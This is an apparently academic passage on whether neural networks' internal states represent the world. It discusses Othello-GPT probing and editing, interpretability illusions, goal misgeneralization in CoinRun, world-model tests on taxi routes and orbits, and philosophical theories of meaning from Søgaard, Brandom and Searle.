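The linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" otherwise. With these labels, a linear probe identified the state of a tile with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 75 per cent when the labels were black and white.

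A linear probe fails on colour for the same reason it fails on units A and B. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black moves next, or if it is "yours" and white moves next, so no weighted sum of "mine or yours" and "whose turn" can give the colour. The rules of Othello treat the two players alike, so a network that records discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same processing for both players. Nanda and colleagues conclude that labels that seem sensible to a person may not suit the model.

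The finding also let the researchers edit the board more simply. They turned one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that tile to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

| Change to one tile | Errors with no edit | Errors with gradient descent | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
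| Changing the disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The model has other ways to find legal moves besides the inner board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a simpler method may often be good enough. But the model was still using the inner board in the second half of the game, because editing it then left only 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

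By Harding's standards, Othello-GPT's activations clearly carry information about the board, and later layers use it. Editing this information gives more specific evidence of use than deleting it would, because the edits let us predict which moves the model will add and drop.

The evidence on misrepresentation is good but less complete. After an edit, the state no longer matches the game that was played, and the model makes the mistakes we would expect from someone who believed the wrong board was the real one. This shows that the state can misrepresent. Harding's test, however, starts from a mistake that the network makes unaided and checks whether correcting the state improves the output. The edits instead start from positions that the model mostly handles correctly and make its board wrong.

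The version of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 games between human players would be a better subject for Harding's test, because its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. If a probe showed that the model's internal state had a tile wrong just before an illegal move, and correcting that tile led the model to predict a legal move instead, the model would have misrepresented the board without a researcher causing the error.

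The model's endgames might be the opposite case. The probes become less accurate late in the game, but the model can still find legal moves. If its internal board is actually wrong at that stage, correcting it might not improve the moves, just as correcting the side streets on Yetman's map would not help a driver who stays on the highway.

### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

An intervention can change the output in the expected way without acting on anything the network normally uses. For example, a layer might have two units, D and P. D is 1 for horses and 0 for cows, but later layers ignore it. P is always 0 on ordinary photographs, but if an intervention activated it, later layers would label the photograph "horse". Neither unit plays any part in how the network normally recognises horses.

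Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the two units, (1, 1)/√2. A horse produces activations (1, 0), so its position along this direction is 1/√2. A cow produces activations (0, 0), so its position is 0. Giving the cow the horse's position changes its activations to (0.5, 0.5). This activates P, which moves the output towards "horse". The direction passes a probing test because D distinguishes horses from cows, and it passes an intervention test because P affects the output.

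Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023, calling it an interpretability illusion. It arises when a researcher patches part of a pattern, as we did to separate the journey planner from its rival. In the example, patching both units in full exposes the illusion, because the cow's activations become (1, 0), P stays at 0, and the output doesn't change. Other researchers have disputed parts of this criticism.

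The edits to Othello-GPT probably did not work by activating a dormant pathway. Such a pathway might make one move more likely, but the edits produced nearly complete lists of legal moves on 2,000 different boards. To do that, a pathway that is inactive in ordinary games would have to apply the rules of Othello to the whole board.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The choice of what to swap causes a more general problem for causal abstraction. A variable in the algorithm may not match particular units, so researchers often use distributed alignment search. This method rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, and rotates the result back. Researchers use gradient descent to search for the rotation that gives the highest interchange accuracy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what would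 happen if any reversible map could replace the rotation.

They proved that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task would then perfectly match every network that performs the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must give different inputs different activations, and for every output there must be some activations in that layer that produce it. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.

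These assumptions suggest how the map, rather than the network, can carry out the algorithm. Since the activations identify the input, the map can calculate from them whatever the algorithm would calculate. After a swap, it can convert the result into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

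Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent could learn such maps. In their task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. With flexible maps, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network performs the task.

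Rotations gave more believable results. In a model with 410 million parameters, interchange accuracy with a rotation roughly followed the model's own ability as training went on, while accuracy with the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But even with rotations, interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so some of it may also have come from the rotation rather than the model.

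The result resembles Newman's objection that some relation with the right structure always exists if any relation counts. A flexible map copies the algorithm, much as we copied the relation V from the four towns. Sutter and colleagues show that requiring the structure to make a causal difference, a natural reply to Newman, is not enough if the researcher can choose any map. The requirement excludes V, which makes no causal difference, but it doesn't exclude the flexible map, because the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts.

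Philosophers of computation have faced a similar problem with an early proposal that a physical system runs a program if we can map the system's states onto the program's so that the transitions match. Critics objected that this made running a program trivially easy. In the 1990s, David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the system's parts must also match the program's structure. Geiger and colleagues develop this reply, but they warn that loose limits on the mapping could allow too many claims about representation, a warning the 2025 proof supports.

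Deciding what the limits should be is harder. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, which is some reason to prefer linear maps. But networks may encode some things nonlinearly, and linear maps would miss them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and compare the problem to the unresolved debate about how flexible a probe should be.

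Testing a map on new cases helps show whether it matches the model's own way of recording a feature. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. A map that matched how the model records who gave the mango should have worked for the new names too.

The proof does little to weaken the Othello result. Nanda and colleagues found their directions by predicting the board, and only afterwards checked whether adding those directions changed the moves. Distributed alignment search instead trains its map to make the swaps succeed. The Othello edits were also simple additions, which could contribute little of the computation credited to the model.

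### What use leaves open

Even a perfect intervention may not solve the disjunction problem. The horse unit has the same activation for a horse as for a cow at dusk, so patching in the activation from either photograph has the same effect. We need to know what the network is for before we can call that activation correct for the horse and wrong for the cow.

The evidence that a state represents a tile is stronger if changing that state affects many outputs. If changing the state for E6 affected only whether the model predicted F5, we could read it as an instruction to play F5. But a disc can help make moves legal along its row, its column and both diagonals. Li and colleagues changed the state for each tile in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's chosen move fell. In the model trained on random games, the tiles that mattered most were those that made the move legal. Whether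 a tile matters therefore depends on the move and the rest of the board, as we would expect if the state represented the tile.

The state might still describe the list of moves instead of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "A4 is empty" points nearly opposite to what the first layer adds when A4 appears in the list, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 across tiles. So the state could mean "A4 is empty" or "A4 is not in the list". Players never remove discs in Othello, so whenever one is true, the other is too. Erasing a disc from the inner board should also have the same effect under either reading.

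The same is true of "mine" and "yours", because the list of moves determines the whole board. Any claim about a tile can be restated as a claim about the list, though often a very complicated one. The impossible boards give some reason to prefer the simpler reading, that the state represents the tile, because no legal list could produce those boards and the model still responded as the rules of Othello require. Someone who thinks the state represents the list could reply that the edit just gave the model inconsistent information about the list.

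Theories based on function may favour the board as what the activations represent, since training rewarded the model for predicting legal moves, and the state of the board determines which moves are legal. But nobody played the 20 million random games. A program generated them, and the only "board" was a set of values in that program. The other version of Othello-GPT learned from games that people had played. Even if its activations had the same structure and responded to edits in the same way, we might still want to say that only that version had learned about games between people. Editing the activations could not show this difference, because it lies in where the training data came from.

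## What changed training and changed environments show

In Othello the list of moves determines the board, so no legal game can pair the same moves with a different board. Most features that occur together in training data are easier to separate. If every photograph of a horse carries a watermark, a researcher can crop out the watermark and check whether the network still recognizes the horse.

Testing a trained network on such photographs shows what its existing states respond to. Training a new network on them changes what training rewards, so the new network's states may represent something else, and its success is weak evidence about the old network.

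### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and training strengthens the choices that lead to reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. A program generated varied levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising one route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

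The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin on the way, so counting the coins it got overstates how often it was seeking them. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper plausibly attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

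A little variety in training largely prevents this failure. Agents did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. These results confirm that the coincidence caused the failure. But these agents were trained differently from the original one, so the results don't show what its states represented.

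Two further tests on the original agent are more informative. The agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the character pass through the end wall. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

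So the critic seems to respond to the wall, or to something near it, and the actor seems to need neither the wall nor the coin. The actor moves right and avoids obstacles, which a network could do without any state that represents a destination. The evidence therefore best supports the view that the actor represents neither the coin nor the end as its destination.

The critic is a better case for comparing theories of content. Suppose it contains a unit that fires at end walls, with or without a coin, and raises the critic's estimate of reward. The experiments measured the critic's output and did not look for such a unit. During training, every firing accompanied both a wall and a coin, so by Dretske's original definition the unit indicated both. On Fodor's theory it means "end wall", because coins elsewhere don't trigger it and its response to the wall doesn't depend on them. Neander's theory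 gives the same answer, because training could favour only a sensitivity the unit had. On Millikan's theory the unit represents a coin, because a high estimate was correct only when there was a coin, so firing at a bare wall is an error. Shea's theory seems to give the same answer as Millikan's, because the wall helped the critic predict reward only when the coin lay beside it.

Moving the coin therefore doesn't settle the dispute between these theories, but it provides evidence needed to apply each of them. It shows what the unit would be sensitive to, which the training levels could not show. It also produces an output from the critic that should count as a mistake under every theory. The critic is trained to predict reward, and at a bare wall it predicts reward that will not come.

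Each test separates only the features a researcher thought to separate. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was seeking yellow things rather than lines. The test doesn't show whether the agent was responding to the colour or to another feature, such as brightness.

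### Many routes to one place

The coin and the wall are both objects in the game's world. It is harder to tell whether a state represents an object or the input that the object produces, because the two usually occur together. But the input can vary while the object stays the same. If a state has the same effects when a dog is near or far, in sun or in shade, that is evidence that its content is distal, meaning that it represents the dog rather than the input. Someone who thinks the content is proximal, meaning that the state represents the input, would have to say that it represents a long list of images, and the only short description of what those images have in common is that they come from a dog.

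The same reasoning applies to a model that receives a sequence of words. A taxi can reach the same corner by going north then east or east then north. The sequence of turns is the proximal input, and the corner is distal. If the model represents the corner, its predictions should be the same after either sequence.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a line of text containing the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained three transformers without giving them the map: one on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks.

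All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could usually decode the current intersection. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence that a model represents the board. In one game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that always gives the seven columns equal probability will propose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full, yet its predictions carry no information about the board. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

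Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations, and counted a model as allowing a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1 per cent. To test compression, they took two routes to the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. To test distinction, they took routes to two different states and listed the shortest continuations that were legal from the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also allowed from only the first state. Precision is the share of the shortest continuations the model allowed from only the first state that were in fact legal from only that state. The last column of the table gives the share of routes that were valid when each turn had a 10 per cent chance of being a forced detour.

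| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the third model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. Random mistakes in following a correct map therefore do not fully explain the model's errors.

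Some of the low scores are less serious than they look. Training on shortest routes doesn't reward a model for giving much probability to a legal turn that no shortest route would take, and this could lower its recall. This doesn't explain low compression scores, because the best way from a corner to a destination doesn't depend on how one reached the corner. But the compression test is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the model gives one step a probability of 1.1 per cent after the first route and 0.9 per cent after the second.

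The third model's activations carry the taxi's position, and the model tells different positions apart almost perfectly and copes with detours. But when different routes lead to the same place, it treats that place differently depending on the route in half of the cases. Most likely, its later layers use the position together with leftover information about the route. On Shea's account, the position could still be part of what the model's states represent, since it helps explain why the routes succeed. The model's predictions do not follow a single coherent map, but this is not enough to conclude that it has no map.

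The same tests separated two versions of Othello-GPT that had looked alike on the usual measures. The version trained on randomly generated games scored well on compression and distinction, while the version trained on championship games scored poorly and failed as soon as the researchers forced it into unexpected moves. The successful edits to the inner board were made on the first version, so they are poor evidence about the second. Random play reaches positions that good players avoid, which weakens the correlation between the board and the usual course of a game.

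Later work suggests that the training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the random routes with an objective that includes predicting its own next internal state, and the reconstructed map was more consistent with the real streets. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models to predict several tokens at once. The models became better at merging routes to the same place but slightly worse at telling different states apart, although an addition to the method improved the balance.

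### Orbits without forces

A model could represent where things are without representing why they move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of a transformer with 109 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' positions. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

Kepler could predict orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force,

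F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In the training data the two methods give the same positions, so accurate predictions can't show which one the model uses. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave it new jobs. In one test, they fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 100 small datasets, each of which asked for a different simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. A model that already organised orbits by these quantities should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

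They also fine-tuned it to predict the force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simpler method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, because the planet's acceleration is F/m₂ = Gm₁/r² and its own mass cancels out. The model therefore may not have been able to learn the forces from orbits alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change during an orbit, so those two examples should determine everything except the effect of distance. The result was no better in a separate test with pairs of bodies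 of similar mass.

A more serious objection is that fine-tuning changes the thing it is meant to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, replicated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning greatly changed the activations in deep layers. The fine-tuned model came to rely on constants such as mass and discarded speed and distance. They instead left their models' weights unchanged and used linear probes, which they say recovered the inverse-square pattern. They report correlations above 0.90 for such probes across their experiments, and about 0.05 where adaptation had destroyed the structure. Fine-tuning isn't always so destructive, though. In their simulation of a turbulent layer of gas, full fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true energy, compared with 0.83 for the best of their own fixed linear probes.

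*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the original model failed and attributes the failure to its design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on these lists after training recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained new models on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions each model received. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

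There is a simple reason why two positions favour the force. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model that sees the last 100 positions can predict the next one by continuing the curve, but a model that sees only the last two must work out the acceleration. The longer context also gave better predictions, so Newton's method had no advantage in training.

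The probes don't show that either model uses what they decode. They also leave a disjunction problem, because Liu and colleagues kept the masses of the sun and planet fixed. Force, acceleration and the inverse square of distance therefore always rose and fell together, and the probes can't distinguish between them. Changing the model's internal state would give better evidence of use. If the later layers calculate the next position from the force, doubling the force along the decoded direction should move the predicted position closer to the sun by the original acceleration × Δt².

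A model could represent planets without representing forces, just as Kepler had beliefs about Mars without knowing Newton's law of gravitation. The orbit study shows that we can't infer which quantities a model tracks from its good predictions. The replies show that we also can't infer which quantities its activations contain from bad transfer.

Fine-tuning on Othello suggests that a model's internal state represents mainly the features of the world that matter for its task, rather than the full state of the world or a record of the input. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the board, the boards often had errors but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The original training had rewarded only legal moves, so a theory based on function would predict that the models represent the tiles that affect legality and not the rest.

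### One world behind different data

In these studies the researchers changed the inputs or the task and kept the model the same. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, instead kept the world the same and changed the data that models receive about it. The world consisted of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The models received only arbitrary codes for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross.

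Models trained on one kind of question arranged the cities in very different ways. Models trained on two or three kinds arranged them more similarly, with a CKA of around 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no kind of question in common. Apart from the codes and the format, their data shared only the layout of the cities. This is a cleaner version of the argument from convergence between images and text, because the match can't come from the habits of photographers or writers.

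The shared layout was still limited as a map. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned a model trained on all seven kinds of question. Fine-tuning on distances to the new cities did not enable the model to use those cities in other kinds of question, but fine-tuning on angles did. The training data and resulting models would also have been identical if the same coordinates had come from craters instead of cities.

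### Text and the world it describes

A model trained only on text receives facts only in written form, so text is its proximal input and the things people write about are distal. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts views on what such a model's words or states can be about. He separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations among expressions, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between expressions and things.

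| Position | Relations among expressions | Reference to things | Source of reference | Defenders include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | None | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | None | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | A structure that matches the world | Pavlick; Lyre |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Chatbots only | Feedback from people | Butlin; Mollo and Millière |
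| 6 | Yes | Yes | Structure and chains of communication | Søgaard |

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nothing can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands, without ever seeing anything the messages are about. Training a model to predict text does reward it for matching the text, even when the text is wrong. Suppose that 70 per cent of guidebooks wrongly put Corley west of Barton and the rest correctly put it east. A model that gives "west" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of about 0.61, while one that gives the true answer, "east", a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 2.11. Training would therefore push the second model towards the wrong answer.

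Søgaard replies that a task defined by form can still produce more than form. Language models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to predict it, and predicting well requires some record of how things are related. In the guidebook case, a model could lower its loss further by recording where Corley is and which writers tend to get it wrong. Such a record would show that the model has more than a list of word sequences. But as with the craters, the record alone may not determine which things it is about. Søgaard claims evidence only for what he calls weak reference, a match with other representations of the world, such as those of image networks.

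Søgaard attributes to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) the view that words get their reference from a history of use. Someone named a town "Corley", other people picked up the name from them, and a model that learns the name from their writing continues that history. On this view, the model refers to Corley even if it puts the town in the wrong place, as a badly informed person does. This explains how the model can be wrong about Corley rather than right about somewhere else.

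Søgaard objects that the view is too permissive, because a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would belong to the same chain. A defender can answer that referring to a town requires much less than understanding what people write about it. The more important limitation here is that the chain of speakers leads to the word "Corley", not to any particular activation pattern. To explain how the pattern could have the same content, we also need an account of how the model produces and uses it.

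According to Søgaard, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) think that reference can come from a later stage of training, when people rate a model's answers. If the raters check a map, training will reward "east" even though most guidebooks have "west". States that help the model give the right answer would then acquire task functions that concern the town. But if the raters believe the guidebooks, the same procedure rewards the error. Feedback can therefore make a state refer to the world only to the extent that facts about the world influence the ratings.

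Søgaard objects to this view by imagining a model that already answers so well that feedback leaves its weights unchanged. The view implies that the model would refer to nothing before the feedback and to real things afterwards, which he considers absurd. This is the Swampman problem again, and someone who accepts that history matters to content will accept the result. Feedback can be why engineers keep a set of weights even when it doesn't lead them to change any.

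### Experiments on a guidebook model

Søgaard proposes tests to decide between closely related positions, but most of them assume part of what is in dispute. For example, he would say that a model refers if its internal structure is rich enough to align with the world and this match explains the model's performance. Someone who thinks that reference requires a chain of speakers could accept that the match exists and explains performance, but still deny that the model refers. Søgaard concedes that his test for whether only chatbots refer is circular.

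An experiment could test the claim that a given model represents only text. Researchers could train a model on the misleading guidebooks, then train it further with a reward that depends on whether travellers who follow its directions arrive. They would then look for the states the model uses to continue a careless guidebook and to direct a traveller to Corley. If editing one state changed the directions but not the guidebook, and editing another did the reverse, the model would have separate states for where Corley is and for what people write about it. A critic could still say that the first state represents "the sort of text that gets people to Corley", but that description already refers to the town. If a single state drove both tasks and continued to put Corley in the west, the better reading would be that the model represents only text.

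No experiment on the network could test the role of causal history in the same way. Suppose a novelist invents four towns and, by coincidence, writes exactly the text that appears in guidebooks to four real ones. If two models started with the same weights, and one trained on the novel and the other on the guidebooks in the same order, they would end up with identical weights and give identical results on every probe and edit. On the view attributed to Mandelkern and Linzen, only the guidebook model's words refer to real towns. We need that difference to say whether "Corley is west of Barton" is a mistake about a real place, though not to predict what either model will output. The reward for successful journeys would eventually distinguish the models too, because no journey to an invented town can succeed.

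## Inference, commitment and belief

In most of the theories so far, an internal state gets its content from something outside the network, such as the horses that trigger it or the training that shaped it. Inferential role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, explains content by the inferential connections among sentences or states. On this view, "Corley is east of Barton" means what it does because of what people infer it from and what they infer from it. For example, anyone who accepts that sentence should also accept that Barton is west of Corley.

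The theory works best for logical words, which don't refer to things. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of "and". Many defenders of the theory hold that two kinds of rule determine its meaning. One lets us infer "A and B" from A together with B, and the other lets us infer A from "A and B", and likewise B. Any word that people used according to these rules would mean "and".

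A unit's connections alone don't determine which logical operation it computes. Suppose a unit takes two inputs, each in state P or state Q. It outputs P if both inputs are P, and Q otherwise. If P means "true" and Q means "false", the unit computes "and". If the meanings are swapped, it computes "or". Something besides these connections must determine which state counts as true, such as which one leads the system to assert a sentence. Chalmers says that use-based theories, including inferential ones, suit abstract concepts better than information-based theories do, but often leave the content indeterminate.

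### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the theory in reply to Bender and Koller, whose octopus had never encountered the things its words referred to. They argue that reference can't be what gives words their meaning in general. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning but can't have a referent. "Postage stamp" has referents, but nobody who knows the term has considered all of them. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone as one. These would all be stamps because they share a role, which is that someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has therefore acquired part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as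 one optional part of a word's role.

They think a model can learn these roles from text because the roles in people's heads helped to produce the text, just as one can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. But they hold that neither the training data nor the training objective determines what a model means, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This conflicts with teleosemantics, because on their view the randomly matched network would mean the same as the trained one.

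Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity, such as the match between models' arrangement of colour terms and people's perception of colours. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role semantics has traditionally also required sensitivity to inferential and compositional relations. Similarity can miss these relations. A model may place "hot" and "cold" close together because they appear in similar sentences, even though an object that is hot all over can't also be cold. To show that a state has the inferential role of "hot", a researcher would have to show that activating it makes the model predict a burn and stop predicting ice. Piantadosi and Hill also cite models' success at answering questions and extending stories, which is better evidence of inference but doesn't identify the states responsible.

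One of their examples bears on the disjunction problem. "Prime numbers or apples" seems an arbitrary category until we learn that these are the topics of conversation with Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. So a content can contain an "or" and still be right, depending on what the system goes on to infer. If a unit's firing leads a network to predict a mane and rule out horns, the unit has the role of "horse". If the network doesn't rule out horns, "horse or cow at dusk" is the better reading. The original horse unit affects only one label, so it has almost no inferential role to examine.

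The theory has its own difficulty explaining error. Suppose someone infers from "this is a whale" that it is a fish. If every inference contributes to meaning, this person has a different concept of whales and has made no mistake. If only some inferences contribute, we need to know which. Piantadosi and Hill allow concepts to grow gradually, as the concept of water did when people discovered its chemical composition. This explains how a concept can change, but not which earlier inferences were errors.

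Researchers remain divided over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that it could.

### Brandom on commitments and entitlements

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom argues that someone who makes a claim takes responsibility for it. They commit themselves to the claim and to whatever follows from it, and other people can ask what entitles them to it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" at red things as reliably as a child, but it doesn't treat "That's coloured" as following from what it said, or "That's green" as ruled out.

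Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Suppose a traveller reads one of the misleading guidebooks and says that Corley is west of Barton. A listener who has a correct map records that she is also committed to the claim that Barton is east of Corley. He doesn't think she is entitled to either claim, because he knows the guidebook is wrong. He might report, "She believes of Corley, which is east of Barton, that it is west of Barton." The words before "that" identify the town using what the listener accepts, and the words after it give the traveller's own commitment. Brandom thinks we use reports of this form to say what a belief is about.

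On this account, the listener finds a misrepresentation when the traveller's commitment conflicts with what the listener takes to be true. The listener may be wrong too, but someone else can assess his commitments in the same way, and no scorekeeper's judgment is final. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism must ground meanings in some interaction with the world. For Brandom, perception can lead someone to make a claim and a claim can lead to action, so looking at a signpost and setting off for Corley are both part of the practice.

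### Searle's college tie

Searle also makes commitment essential to language, and illustrates this with the college ties that men wore at Oxford when he lived there. He was a member of Christ Church, so if he had worn a Balliol tie to mislead people, he would have deceived them without lying. If someone had asked whether he was a member of Balliol and he had said "Yes", he would have lied. To lie, a speaker must be able to commit himself explicitly to the truth of a proposition, and wearing a tie doesn't do that.

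The tie still meets many of Harding's requirements for a representation. It carries information about the wearer's college, other people use that information, and it can mislead them. Commitment is therefore a further condition. The horse unit is more like the tie than like the spoken "Yes", because its firing can cause the network to mislabel a cow without anyone claiming that the cow is a horse.

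Commitment would give representation a direction, which resemblance could not. Searle separates the content of a speech act from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. A map he draws of the streets near his house is an assertion about how they run. If he adds a line to show a visitor the way to the supermarket, the map becomes an instruction. If the line shows a route he is committed to taking himself, it becomes a kind of promise. The drawing resembles the streets in all three cases, but a different person may be at fault for a mismatch. If the map of the streets is wrong, Searle has made a false claim about the streets, but nobody has used the streets to make a claim about the map.

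This also deals with the builders' plan, which was a problem for Demski's rule that the representation is whichever side was optimised to fit the other. The plan is an instruction, so if the house doesn't match it, the builders are at fault.

### Whether commitment needs a mind that already represents

Someone has to make the commitment, and that person seems to need a mind that already represents things. Absher's *Against Expressionism* describes Searle's 1983 account, in which marks and sounds represent because speakers intend them to have conditions of satisfaction, meaning the states of affairs that would make a claim true or fulfil an order. Searle takes beliefs and intentions to represent intrinsically. Like the appeal to a painter's intention, this account relies on states of mind that are already directed at things, which is what we wanted to explain.

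Absher doubts that intrinsic representation is an answer, and draws on an example from Wittgenstein. Someone can follow an arrow only by interpreting it, since they could read it as pointing towards its head or its tail. Imagining a second arrow alongside the first doesn't help, because the second could also be read either way. Searle would reply that a belief can't be read in different ways. Absher objects that Searle would be deciding to treat the belief as needing no interpretation, not discovering that it needs none.

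Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, distinguishes scientists' models and diagrams from states of the nervous system. Models and diagrams represent because of their users' mental states, a view he takes from Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen. States of the nervous system serve other mechanisms in the same system, and this causal role gives them their direction. If so, commitment could explain how public signs represent, and something like Shea's exploitation could explain how internal states do. Astobiza makes a related complaint about the philosopher Mauricio Suárez, who holds that a model represents its target if it has "representational force" towards the target and allows people to draw inferences about it. Suárez doesn't explain this force, even though it gives the relation its direction.

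Brandom can resist the charge of circularity better than Searle, because he treats commitment as a social status. A raised hand at an auction can commit a bidder to paying, whatever the bidder had in mind. Similarly, a claim commits a speaker because of how others treat her. But they must treat the traveller as having said that Corley is west of Barton, not merely discourage her from making a certain noise. If that requires them to represent her claim, the account is circular again. If it requires only a pattern of rewards and punishments, we need to know why that pattern amounts to holding her to that claim. Commitment seems more convincing as an account of assertion than of how anything first came to represent, since on several of the theories we have considered, a frog can misrepresent a pellet without having committed itself to anything.

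### Whether a network answers to anyone

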